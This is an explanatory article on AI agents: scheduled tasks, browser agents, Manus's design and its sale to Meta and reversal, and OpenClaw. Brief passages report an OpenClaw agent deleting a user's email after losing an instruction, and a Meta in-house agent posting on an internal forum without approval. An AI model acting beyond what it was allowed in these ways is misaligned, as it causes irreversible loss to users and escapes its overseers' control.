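The software gives the model the stored instruction, the current date and time, and a list of tools. The run can use the user's connected accounts, within the permissions they granted. According to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, sending a message or changing outside data may require approval, in which case the task pauses until the user reviews it. When the run ends, the service stores the result and can notify the user by email or on their phone.

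Saved state is the information that one run leaves for the next. Without it, a daily search for rental flats would list the same flats every day. The state can be as small as the time of the last run or as large as a whole conversation. Manus' *Introducing Scheduled Tasks 2.0*, from May 2026, describes a choice between starting a separate task for each run and continuing in an existing one, with its files, instructions and earlier results. In the first version, each run could become a new task, and users had to search through them for their results. Continuing in one conversation avoids this, but the text grows with every run, which costs more, and the model may keep relying on an early mistake.

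### One-off tasks, recurring tasks and background work

A one-off task, such as a reminder to renew a passport, runs once. A recurring task repeats the same instruction at set times. A monitoring task also runs repeatedly, but notifies the user only when something relevant has changed, such as a parcel's delivery status.

An event-triggered task starts when something happens in another service, such as a new email arriving. It differs from monitoring mostly in how soon it responds and how often it runs. An hourly check finds a new email half an hour late on average and runs 24 times a day, even if no email arrives. An event-triggered task can start soon after an email arrives and doesn't run if none does. In ChatGPT, these tasks can respond to activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, up to a combined 30 times an hour per user.

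Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes similar triggers for Gemini Spark, an agent unrelated to Meta's Muse Spark. Gemini Spark can respond to emails that match a filter or to developments in news, finance, sport and local events. Google advises against using these monitors for anything urgent, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale.

A background agent has a goal instead of an instruction to repeat. If its job is to sell a car, it might write the advert, wait for offers, answer questions and lower the price a week later. Timers and events can still start each piece of work, but the agent decides what to do next. OpenAI introduced agents of this kind, called dots, on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Muse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describes them as "always-on agents", each with its own cloud computer.

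### A daily briefing, step by step

Suppose someone in New York asks for a briefing every weekday at seven, covering the day's appointments and any emails that need an answer. One run could go like this:

1. At 7:00 the timer starts the run. The software gives the model the instruction, the date and the user's time zone.
2. The model requests the day's calendar entries. There is a budget review at 10:00, a dentist's appointment at 11:00 and a dinner at 19:30.
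3. The model requests all emails received since the last run. In one of them, a colleague has moved the budget review to 11:00.
4. The model compares the email with the calendar and finds that the review now clashes with the dentist. It puts this at the top of the briefing, followed by two emails that need an answer.
5. The software saves the time up to which it has read the email, stores the briefing and sends a notification.

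The saved time matters most on Mondays, when it extends the search back to Friday morning. An instruction to read yesterday's email would cover only Sunday and miss everything from Friday afternoon and Saturday.

In this task the model only reads and reports, so a mistake does little damage if the user notices it. If the model also replied to the colleague, a mistake would reach someone else before the user woke up.

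### How scheduled runs fail

An expired login is one of the simplest failures. The calendar service rejects the request, and the software should report the error and prompt the user to sign in again. If it passes the model an empty list instead, the briefing may show the day as free.

Time zones cause subtler errors. Many servers keep time in UTC, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter and four in summer, so a timer fixed at 12:00 UTC delivers the briefing at 7:00 in January and at 8:00 in July. In winter, the UTC day ends at 19:00 in New York, so a calendar search for that day's entries would miss the dinner at 19:30. A shared ChatGPT task also keeps its original time zone, so the recipient may need to adjust it.

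Repeated actions are more serious. Suppose a task emails a rota to a team every Friday, and the connection breaks after the email has gone out but before the software has recorded it. Trying again would send everyone the rota twice, but if the software never tries again, nobody gets a rota when the connection breaks before the email is sent. A common remedy is to give each action a unique identifier so that the receiving service, if it supports them, can recognise a second attempt and ignore it.

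A task can also run without errors but use outdated information. When Gemini's scheduled actions rolled out widely in 2025, 9to5Google reported that an action involving location used the location where the user had created it. Someone who set up a weather report at home and then travelled would still get the weather for home.

Scheduled tasks sometimes do not run. A Gemini Spark schedule does not run if the user has reached their usage limit or already has 15 tasks running, and heavy traffic can delay it. ChatGPT may pause an inactive task, and it pauses a task when the user deletes its conversation. According to Anthropic, a Claude Cowork task that works in a folder on the user's computer runs only while the computer is awake and the Claude app is open.

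Users are there to notice when an ordinary chatbot answer is wrong, but they may not notice when a scheduled task fails. A missing daily briefing is fairly easy to spot, but a monitoring task sends no message either when nothing has changed or when it has broken. A weekly message confirming that the task is still running would help users tell the difference.

### Reliability over many runs

Small failure rates add up when a task runs every day. If each run has a 97% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that thirty in a row succeed is 0.97^30, or about 40%. The user can expect roughly one bad briefing a month and eleven a year. For a 90% chance of thirty good runs, each run would need to succeed about 99.65% of the time.

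Even a 97% success rate is hard to reach, because each run has several steps. If reading the calendar, reading the email and writing the summary each succeed 99% of the time, the whole run succeeds about 97% of the time.

Retries help when the software can detect a failure. With one retry, a run fails only if both attempts do, which happens 0.09% of the time, and the chance of thirty good runs rises to about 97%. But software can detect an error message much more easily than a briefing that leaves out a meeting. If it detects only half the failures, the chance of thirty good runs is about 63%.

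In practice, failures often come in clusters. A task that works for 291 days and then fails for nine because of an expired login also has a 3% failure rate. Its user is more likely to have a perfect month than someone whose failures are scattered at random, but will get nine bad briefings in a row.

False alerts also add up. An hourly monitor runs 720 times in thirty days, so if it wrongly reports a change in 1% of its checks, it sends about seven false alerts a month. Users who get too many may stop reading the alerts, including the correct ones.

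### The Tasks menu and its rivals

TestingCatalog mentioned only recurring prompts in the February menu, while PhoneArena also listed one-time tasks. Neither outlet described a task that had run. It was also unclear how many tasks a user could have, how often they could run, and whether they could read a connected calendar.

Scheduling was already well established elsewhere. OpenAI launched a beta version of the feature in ChatGPT on 14 January 2025, almost thirteen months before the sighting. *ChatGPT Can Now Schedule Tasks in Advance* (Crouse, 2025) reports that subscribers to the Plus, Team and Pro plans could schedule up to ten tasks, such as reminders, weather reports and news briefings.

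Google followed on 6 June 2025 with scheduled actions in Gemini, for subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans and some business and education customers. *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app* (Citron, 2025) gave the example of a morning summary of the user's calendar and unread emails. The wider rollout began around 1 July, with a limit of ten active actions, according to Android Authority's *Gemini now lets you schedule tasks ahead of time* (2025).

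ChatGPT's limits now depend on the plan. Free and Go users can have three active tasks, Plus subscribers five, Business and Edu users ten, and Pro and Enterprise users fifteen. Plus subscribers have half the allowance they had in the beta. Free users can run a task at most once a day and choose only a rough time, such as the morning, while eligible paid plans allow hourly tasks and exact times.

Gemini Spark allows more active schedules, up to 50. But it requires Google's AI Ultra subscription, and Google does not offer it in several large markets, including the UK, the European Economic Area, India and Japan.

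### The July release in Meta AI

Recurring tasks reached Meta AI five and a half months after the sighting. Meta (2026) listed a weekly meal plan, an afternoon update on trends and a running schedule that arrives every Monday morning as examples. Users could also choose a time for a daily briefing, which summarises their calendar and points out double bookings and changed plans. Meta also gave the example of an alert about new sneaker releases, but did not explain whether the assistant would monitor for these or search at set times.

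This closely matches what TestingCatalog had expected from Tasks, so the trace was good evidence of what Meta was building. The announcement does not mention a menu called Tasks, so it is unknown whether Meta finished the February menu or replaced it.

Meta said Muse Spark 1.1's ability to plan and work with apps made the new features possible. That is plausible for a task like arranging a birthday dinner, where the assistant has to find restaurants and a free evening. It is a less convincing explanation of why users had to wait for simple recurring prompts, which ChatGPT had offered with much older models.

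Meta did not announce how many tasks a person could have or how often they could run, so its limits cannot be compared with those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Its briefing seemed narrower than Gemini's from 2025. Meta AI could now read Gmail, but the company described the briefing as drawing on the calendar and did not mention email.

### Timed and background work in Muse

Muse is better suited to long jobs because each user's agent runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, so the user's phone or laptop doesn't have to stay on. Sheasha writes that this computer can handle several subagents and "crons" (jobs set to start at particular times) at once.

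According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent keeps working after the user closes the app and returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval. It also keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do. This record could help with errors made while the user was away, but only if the user reads it. Users can adjust how proactive the agent is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

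Meta's staff used Muse from early 2026 and gave it access to their inboxes and calendars. Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned", but does not describe what went wrong or give a failure rate.

*I tried Meta Muse for a week* (Radochia, 2026) gives the most detailed account of scheduled work in Muse. Radochia had the agent collect news every couple of hours and search eBay twice a day for vintage electronics. The first eBay searches returned items in bad condition or of the wrong kind. Radochia then asked for items that were new in box or in excellent condition and available to buy immediately, sorted by newest. After that, the searches worked well and saved about half an hour each evening.

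The early trouble came from a vague instruction, which is easier to fix than an unreliable agent. The first few runs of a new task still need checking, because an unclear instruction will produce the same poor results twice a day until somebody changes it.

Radochia's tasks together used about 6% of Muse's free weekly allowance per day, or 42% over a week. Heavier users can pay $20 a month for 500 million tokens a week, or $100 a month for 3 billion.

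Tom's Guide's *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts* was also favorable. Both reviews are good evidence that an ordinary user can set up useful tasks, but neither tests long-term reliability. A search that runs twice a day runs only fourteen times in a week, and an agent that failed one run in ten on average would still have a 23% chance of completing them all without a mistake.

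## Manus and the browser agent

A browser agent operates websites by reading pages, clicking and typing, so it can use services that have no connector. In February 2026 Meta AI's code contained traces of one, along with references to Manus, the agent company that Meta had just bought. In April China ordered the companies to undo the purchase, and by 1 September Manus was independent again. A week later Meta launched its own agent, Muse, with a built-in browser, but there is no firm evidence that this browser came from Manus.

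### One booking, step by step

Suppose someone wants a table for two at about half past seven on Saturday 12 December, at a restaurant that takes bookings only on its website. The agent opens the site, then repeatedly reads the page, chooses an action, carries it out and checks the result.

An agent can read a page as an image. The software takes a screenshot, and the model gives the position of its next click, such as 640 pixels from the left and 410 from the top. Alternatively, it can read the page's structure, the set of labelled elements that the browser builds from the site's code. Software can reduce the structure to a short list, as in this made-up example:

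```text
[4]  button    "Accept all cookies"
[11] dropdown  "Guests": 2
[15] button    "Sat 12 Dec": selected
[22] button    "19:00"
[23] button    "19:30": unavailable
[24] button    "20:00"
```

The model can now click element 22 without working out its position on the screen. Page structure gives the exact text, but it can leave out information shown only in a picture, such as a floor plan with the free tables in green. A screenshot includes the floor plan, but the model may misread small print or click slightly to one side of a button. An agent can also use both page structure and screenshots.

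The booking could go like this:

1. The agent finds a cookie notice covering the form and closes it.
2. It selects two guests and 12 December, then reads the page again to see the available times.
3. Half past seven is full. The user asked for "about" that time, so the agent chooses 19:00.
4. It enters the user's name and phone number, then reads the form back to check for mistakes.
5. It shows the user the restaurant, date, time and any deposit, and waits for approval.
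6. It presses the final button and looks for a confirmation number.

Without the last check, the agent might report a booking that doesn't exist. If the page shows an error, the agent should look for an existing reservation before trying again, because the restaurant may have accepted the first attempt.

### Where the booking can fail

Pop-ups are a common obstacle. An agent that reads only the page structure may find the 19:00 button and try to click it while a newsletter offer is covering it, so the click lands on the offer.

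Changed layouts cause browser agents less trouble than they caused older automation. A script that always clicks the third button fails when the restaurant adds another time, whereas a language model can look for the label. But a page can also change after the agent reads it and before it clicks. If a banner loads late and pushes the times down, a click at the old position may select the wrong one. The agent can correct this only if it checks which time the page now shows.

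Some forms are difficult for a browser agent even when nothing unexpected happens. When Manus introduced an extension for people's own browsers in November 2025, it warned that drag-and-drop and multi-step forms might not work perfectly. Many booking forms have several steps.

The agent usually needs the user's help to log in. The restaurant's site might require an account, a code sent by text message, or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs). Manus' *What is Cloud Browser?* describes a "Take Over" feature for these cases, in which the user receives a notification, completes the check and hands the browser back. OpenAI chose a more limited design for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task may stop at a CAPTCHA or a sign-in page, and at launch the browser could not use saved cookies to sign in.

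A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser. With the user's consent, Manus saves cookies after a login and loads them into the browser for later tasks, according to Manus' *Introducing Cloud Browser*. Manus doesn't store the password, but a valid login cookie can be enough to use the account. Users can delete their saved cookies, though browser sessions already open may stay logged in.

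A site may also forbid agents in its terms or block them. Manus's cloud browser connects from a data centre, which some websites treat as a sign of automation. Manus recommends its extension for such sites because it works through the user's own browser and internet connection. This may get the agent past a block, but if the restaurant's terms ban automated bookings, the ban still applies.

### How researchers test browser agents

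Small error rates add up within one task, as they do over many scheduled runs. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) puts the average Manus task at around 50 tool calls. If each call had an independent 99% chance of being right and the agent could not correct its mistakes, it would complete about 61% of 50-call tasks. If it noticed and fixed nine out of ten mistakes, it would complete about 95%.

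Benchmarks for browser agents use either copies of websites or the live web. WebArena, from 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum and other sites. Software checks the outcome, for example whether the agent changed the right order. In the original tests, the best agent used GPT-4 and completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. Online-Mind2Web, from 2025, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. OpenAI's Operator had the highest success rate in the first comparison, at 61%.

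Copied websites give every agent the same test, but they leave out many of the CAPTCHAs, blocks and pop-ups that agents meet in practice. Live websites include these obstacles but change over time, so scores from different months are hard to compare. Both sets of results are also too old to show how well today's agents work. Ji criticizes public benchmarks for mostly measuring success under ideal conditions and rarely testing whether an agent can recover from an error.

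### How Manus runs its agent

Manus began in early 2025 as an invitation-only test version, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Its developers built the agent around other companies' models, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Ji, one of the founders, explains that training their own model would have meant waiting weeks for each improvement instead of hours. Using existing models also let Manus benefit whenever those models improved.

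Each task runs on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software in a data centre. According to Manus, the machine has a browser, a file system and internet access, and the agent can change anything on it, even wipe the disk. Any damage stays inside that machine, and Manus creates a new one if necessary. Unused machines go to sleep. Manus may recycle them after 7 days for free users or 21 days for Pro subscribers, and then restores uploaded and finished files but not temporary ones.

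The company E2B supplies the technology for these machines. In *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*, E2B employee Tizkova writes that a planner agent divides each request into subtasks, which executor agents carry out.

#### The growing record of a task

After each step of the loop, software adds the action and its result to the context, the text that the model reads next. The context keeps growing, while the model usually writes only a short tool call. Ji reports an average of 100 input tokens for each output token.

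Rereading the context would be expensive without a cache, which stores the model's earlier processing of the same text. In 2025, Ji listed Claude Sonnet's prices as $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. Suppose a task has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The model would read 2.55 million tokens, which would cost $7.65 without a cache. With a cache, only 100,000 of those tokens would be charged at the full price, and the cost would fall to about $1.04.

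Tasks of this size seem realistic, given Manus's usage figures. Manus says that by late December 2025 its agent had processed more than 147 trillion tokens and created over 80 million virtual computers. That averages roughly 1.8 million tokens per computer.

The cache works only while the beginning of the context stays the same. If a developer puts the current time there, down to the second, the model must reprocess everything after it at every step. Manus therefore adds new material only at the end. It also keeps all tool descriptions in place and blocks the model from choosing certain tools at certain moments. All browser tools have names starting with `browser_`, so the software can allow or block them as a group.

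Web pages can still fill the context. Manus can remove a page's text and keep its address, so the agent can open the page again. This works better for an encyclopedia article than for a list of free restaurant tables, which may change before the agent reopens it.

During complex tasks, the agent keeps a to-do list in a file and rewrites it as it works, which repeats the goal near the end of the context. Manus also leaves failed actions in the context, because Ji's team found that the model was then less likely to repeat them. But the model can copy too much from its own record. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 CVs, it often repeated similar actions, so the developers added small variations in wording and format.

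Ji presents these methods as lessons from rebuilding the system four times, and does not give test results for each one. His account is good evidence of how Manus worked in July 2025, but weaker evidence that each method improves an agent.

### Manus and Sierra in the February code

TestingCatalog found mentions of "a Manus AI agent and a browser agent" in Meta AI's code. These could have been two projects or two names for one, since Manus's agent already had a browser. TestingCatalog's post on X combined them into a "Manus browser agent", which was more specific than the evidence supported.

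The code also contained a model entry named Sierra, which TestingCatalog took to be the browser agent. Selecting an entry in a model menu can start an agent, so Sierra was not necessarily a new language model. It could have been Manus's agent under another name or Meta's own browser agent. TestingCatalog expected Sierra to ship soon, possibly with Avocado, even though it judged the browser agent unfinished. Meta does not appear to have released anything called Sierra.

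TestingCatalog also linked the entries for Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude to the Manus integration. This is plausible because Manus relied on models from the same three companies. To run Manus's agent inside Meta AI, Meta needed access to those models or a replacement. But the integration does not explain why Meta AI later seemed to send ordinary search queries to Gemini.

The Chinese government had been reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus for a month when the February report came out. The review was a further reason to doubt that a Manus agent would reach Meta AI, but the report did not mention it.

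### The purchase of Manus

Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025), the companies had reached a deal worth more than $2 billion in about ten days. Manus had recently passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, eight months after its launch. Meta planned to keep selling the service and to put Manus's agents into its own products, "including in Meta AI", as Fortune reported.

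Manus had moved from China to Singapore in July 2025, and its early investors reportedly included the Chinese companies Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China.

Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), though some later coverage called it a proposed deal that fell through. China therefore had to reverse a completed sale, which is harder than stopping one in advance.

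### China's review and order

The commerce ministry made its first public statement on 8 January 2026, when its spokesperson He Yadong announced a review of whether the purchase complied with rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* translates his remarks. The Financial Times had reported that officials were examining whether Manus needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell them to Meta. Geopolitechs thought China might not penalise Manus, because the company seemed to have left the country completely.

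Meta and Manus continued to connect their products during the review. On 18 March Manus published posts on linking its agent to Instagram, Instagram's Creator Marketplace and Meta Ads Manager, which businesses use to run advertisements. That month China also reportedly barred Manus's founders from leaving China, even though the company was based in Singapore.

On 27 April, an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in the Manus acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the commission's one-line statement did not name Meta or explain the decision.

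Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". Beijing had not published any specific objection, and Meta did not publicly address one.

#### Beijing's likely grounds

The office made its decision under rules that took effect in 2021 for reviewing the security of foreign investments. Zhou explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that the rules cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, including purchases that give a foreign company control of a business with "key technologies". Control can mean owning more than half of a company or having a material influence on its decisions, staff or technology. The authorities can make the parties reverse a prohibited deal.

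Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, suggests several reasons for the decision. Manus's developers had created much of its technology in China, so selling it abroad may have required approval. The company may also have held sensitive data connected to China. Officials may have seen the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese regulation, and may not have wanted a major US company to acquire a leading Chinese agent developer.

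These are Zhou's inferences, and the evidence for them varies. The concern about technology has the best support, because the commerce ministry named export controls and technology trade in January. These rules could matter even if Manus had no language model of its own. Zhou's list of technology that officials might want to control includes algorithms, system design and methods of coordinating several models, and Manus's developers had done most of their work in these areas.

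The concern about data is harder to assess. Manus said in August that it stored its data in the US and Singapore, and it had promised not to train models on users' data. Neither statement shows where Manus kept its data before it left China.

The main legal question was whether China had authority over the sale. The company behind Manus, Butterfly Effect Pte, was in Singapore but had grown out of businesses registered in Beijing. Zhou argues that Chinese regulators look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from, not only at where its parent company is registered. On this view, moving the headquarters and closing the Chinese operations did not remove the sale from China's authority. The opposing argument is that a country's control over foreign investment should end when the business has left. Meta complied with the order without publicly testing that argument in court.

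### How the companies separated

Meta had already integrated Manus's operations by the time of the order, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) by the law firm O'Melveny. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that Meta had begun putting Manus technology into its chatbots and its services on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so the separation had to cover more than share ownership.

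In June, *Meta Starts Unwinding Manus Deal by Splitting Operations, Data* (Fan and Griffin, 2026) reported that Meta had separated its operations from Manus's, stopped sharing data and barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had also told its own staff to phase out Manus, and that Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back.

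The eventual price was reportedly twice as high. Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). If that figure is right, Meta recovered roughly what it had paid. The sale also brought back the Chinese investors whose departure Meta had promised in December.

#### The deletion of user data

On 11 August Manus told its users it would delete some of their data on 23 and 24 August. *A Note to Our Users* (2026) attributes the deletion to the separation from Meta and to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", but does not name them. The notice gives deadlines in US Eastern and Central European time as well as Singapore time, which suggests many of the affected users lived in the US or Europe.

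The deletion covered data from 29 December 2025 onwards, when Meta owned Manus. What an affected user lost depended on the age of the account, according to Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026):

| Affected individual account | What Manus deleted |
|---|---|
| Opened before the purchase, with no later change to the email address or user information | Tasks created or updated since the purchase, and permissions for connectors |
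| Opened after the purchase, or with such a change | The whole account, including all tasks and subscriptions |

Manus did not delete anything from unaffected accounts. Affected users could download a backup before the deletion and upload it again from 25 August. Those who made no backup permanently lost their deleted tasks, along with any websites and presentations Manus had made in them. Manus cancelled subscriptions affected users had started after the purchase and gave partial refunds.

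On 1 September Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations under its founders. Caixin names them as Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao. Ji wrote the 2025 article on Manus's methods.

### What Meta kept

Meta lost Manus, its subscription business and its founders' work on future products. Neither company has published the terms of the separation, so it is unknown whether Meta had to remove the Manus code it had begun to integrate into its own products or could keep any of it under a licence.

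Meta's engineers would still know what they had learned from Manus. They had been able to work with it for more than five months before the reports of a data split in June. Some of this knowledge was never exclusive to Meta, since Ji had publicly described Manus's main methods five months before the purchase. Any competitor could use a to-do list, keep failed actions in the context, or give each task its own virtual machine.

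Muse's browser is the most obvious place to look for Manus's influence. Both agents work on cloud computers, but Manus normally creates a new one for each task, while Muse keeps the same one between tasks. Manus later offered an always-on computer too.

This resemblance is weak evidence of a shared origin, because OpenAI's dots also have their own cloud computers. Manus could have influenced Muse, since Meta's staff were already using Muse in early 2026, when Meta owned Manus. The Information's *Ai Agent Hatch* page describes Hatch, which became Muse, as Meta's consumer version of OpenClaw, but Muse's browser could still be based on Manus's work. An account from the engineers who built the browser, or code that it shares with Manus, would be much better evidence.

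## The OpenClaw integration and Meta's own personal agent

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps. In February 2026 Meta AI's code referred to an "OpenClaw agent", but Meta does not appear to have released any OpenClaw integration. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, an agent that runs in its cloud and has many of the same features as OpenClaw. Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, but no direct evidence connects it to the "OpenClaw agent" in the code.

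### Where OpenClaw came from

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a command-line tool for sending and receiving WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, traced the name changes through the project's history, from Warelay to Clawdis, Clawdbot, Moltbot and then, on 30 January 2026, OpenClaw. Steinberger dropped the name Clawdbot after Anthropic complained about its trademark.

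By mid-February, 600 people had contributed code, and the project had 196,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. "Claw" was also becoming a general word for similar agents. Willison defines them as agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging apps, and can follow direct instructions and schedule tasks.

### How OpenClaw works

The central part is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's computer. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, it handles all messaging channels, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. Phones and other computers can also connect to it and let the agent use their camera, location or screen recording. The user normally has to approve a new device first.

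Suppose someone on a train asks their agent over Telegram which plumber they used last winter:

1. Telegram delivers the message to the gateway on the home computer.
2. The software combines the message with the earlier conversation and the agent's instruction files, and sends all of this to a language model.
3. The model issues a tool call to search the agent's notes for "plumber".
4. The computer runs the search and returns a note from January with a name and a phone number.
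5. The model writes an answer, and the gateway sends it back through Telegram.

The agent can't answer if the home computer it runs on is off, so some people bought a small computer to leave running. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy bought a Mac mini to experiment with agents of this kind, although he was wary of running OpenClaw itself.

#### Skills and memory

OpenClaw keeps the agent's instructions and memory in ordinary text files, which the user can open and edit. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the standard ones:

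- `AGENTS.md` contains the operating instructions, `SOUL.md` the agent's personality and limits, and `USER.md` a description of the user. The software loads all three in every session.
- `MEMORY.md` holds long-term memories. The agent should load it only in private conversations, so that personal details don't turn up in a group chat.
- A dated file for each day serves as a log. The agent normally reads today's and yesterday's.
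- The `skills` folder holds instructions for particular jobs, such as how to use a certain email program.

OpenClaw's *Memory* explains that the model "remembers" only what the software writes to disk. An instruction that exists only in the chat can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to make room. Summer Yue of Meta discovered this when her agent began deleting her email.

#### The timer

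OpenClaw can also start work without a message from the user. In the spring of 2026 it did this with a "heartbeat", which woke the agent every 30 minutes by default. The model read a short checklist, which might include checking for urgent email, and decided whether anything needed the user's attention. If nothing did, it replied with a fixed phrase that the software discarded, so the user was not disturbed.

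These checks cost money even when they find nothing. OpenClaw estimated that one check with the full conversation history could use about 100,000 tokens. At 48 checks a day, that is 4.8 million tokens, or $14.40 a day at Claude Sonnet's 2025 price of $3 per million new input tokens. Starting each check in a fresh session reduces its use to 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the daily cost to between 29 and 72 cents.

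By November the developers had replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own instructions, model and history. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* says the standard setup creates one job, called "Proactive check", that still runs every 30 minutes. The user can change or delete it.

#### The choice of model

OpenClaw has no language model of its own. The user signs in to one of dozens of supported providers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and chooses a default model. OpenClaw can also use a model that runs on the user's own computer. The unofficial guide *Architecture Overview* suggests a strong model for difficult reasoning, a cheap one for the regular checks and a local one for private matters.

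### Bring your own key

"Bring your own key" means that the user, not the software's maker, has the account with the model provider. The user creates an API key on the provider's website and pastes it into the software, which attaches the key to every request. The provider charges the user for each token. Anyone who obtains the key can run up charges on the user's account. OpenClaw keeps keys outside the folder that holds the agent's memory and advises users not to include them in backups of that folder.

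Using an API key usually costs a heavy user more than a flat monthly subscription. In March 2026 Anthropic began limiting the use of its Pro and Max subscriptions in agents like OpenClaw, according to Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026). Hugging Face, which hosts open models, recommended switching to one, either on a hosted service or on the user's own hardware. It has a commercial interest in the first option, but it fairly describes the second as having no API costs and giving the user more privacy. The user still has to buy a computer that can run the model, and the model may be weaker.

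Even when OpenClaw runs at home, the provider of any outside model it uses receives everything the model reads, which may include emails, notes and the memory files. The messaging service also carries the conversation.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the model | Who receives the text it reads |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with an API key | The user, per token | The model provider |
| OpenClaw with a local model | The user, through hardware and electricity | No outside provider |
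| Meta AI with the user's own key | The user, per token | The model provider, and probably Meta |
| Muse | Meta, partly from subscriptions | Meta |

Meta never described how a user's key would work in Meta AI, so that row is a guess based on how chat websites normally work. The text would probably pass through Meta's servers before reaching the provider. People who chose OpenClaw to keep their data away from large companies would then have to trust Meta as well.

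### What the "OpenClaw agent" could have been

The February trace has two plausible readings. Meta AI might have become another messaging channel, like Telegram, for an agent that the user already ran at home. The gateway, files and key would have stayed on the user's machine. Or Meta might have planned to run OpenClaw, or something built on it, on its own servers, so that people could use such an agent without installing anything.

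TestingCatalog thought the integration might appear among the app connections, which would suggest a link to an outside agent. But it also described a mode in which people could enter a key and choose any model. An agent running on a user's own computer would already have a key, so the user would not need to enter one in Meta AI. The mode fits better with an agent on Meta's servers, or with an option to run Meta AI on another company's model.

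Meta could also have planned both. A week later, TestingCatalog described the idea as chatting with always-on agents in Meta AI, "with an option to connect to self-hosted OpenClaw agents too". The Chinese company Moonshot AI released this combination that same weekend in its Kimi app, where paying users could talk to an OpenClaw agent and connect agents they hosted themselves.

Meta's announcements of new Meta AI features in April, May and July did not include an OpenClaw connection or a way for users to enter their own key. Meta probably dropped the plan or never took it beyond an experiment.

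Manus, which Meta then owned, did release a similar always-on agent in mid-February, which people could reach through Telegram. TestingCatalog thought OpenClaw powered it, reported good early impressions of its abilities, and warned that it used up credits quickly. Telegram suspended the agent's account over the weekend, but the account was back the next day. The agent did not work at first with WhatsApp, which Meta also owned. OpenClaw users could already reach their agents through WhatsApp without any help from Meta.

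### Steinberger and Moltbook

While TestingCatalog was reporting on the integration, Steinberger was deciding where to work next, and Meta and OpenAI were rumoured options. On 14 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that an independent foundation would take over OpenClaw. Meta had reportedly tried to hire him, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI agent plans reportedly include an OpenClaw competitor*.

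The timing is the only evidence that Meta abandoned the integration because it lost Steinberger. He created OpenClaw, but its licence lets any company use the code, so Meta didn't need him to build on it.

Meta hired the founders of Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post messages to one another. Moltbook had gone viral at the end of January, when many of the agents posting there ran on OpenClaw. Some observers thought the agents' conversations showed machines conspiring against people, but Willison told the New York Times that most of it was "complete slop" and that the agents were acting out science fiction from their training data. Engadget called the forum "probably overhyped". Its founders had experience with a service for large numbers of agents, but it is not known whether they worked on Muse.

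### Hatch

In March, Meta confirmed that an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026). The agent may have been an early version of Muse or a separate tool.

On Meta's spring earnings call, Zuckerberg called OpenClaw "exciting" but said it was too complicated for most people to set up and that Meta's agents should be more accessible. Users did have to install the gateway, connect a messaging account, obtain access to a model and keep a computer running. OpenClaw's developers evidently saw the same problem, because version 2.0, released on 30 August, had a faster installation and a new interface.

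In early May, The Information reported that Meta was building an "OpenClaw-inspired" agent called Hatch. According to Engadget's summary of the report, Meta had tested Hatch on simulated versions of DoorDash, Reddit and Outlook, where mistakes would not lead to real orders or emails. Meta also wanted the agent to let people buy things they saw in Instagram videos, in competition with TikTok Shop.

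The tests reportedly used Anthropic's models, and Meta planned to move Hatch to Muse Spark later. This was sensible because Muse Spark was still weak at long agent tasks that spring, and with a stronger model, Meta's engineers could more easily tell whether a failure came from the model or from their own software.

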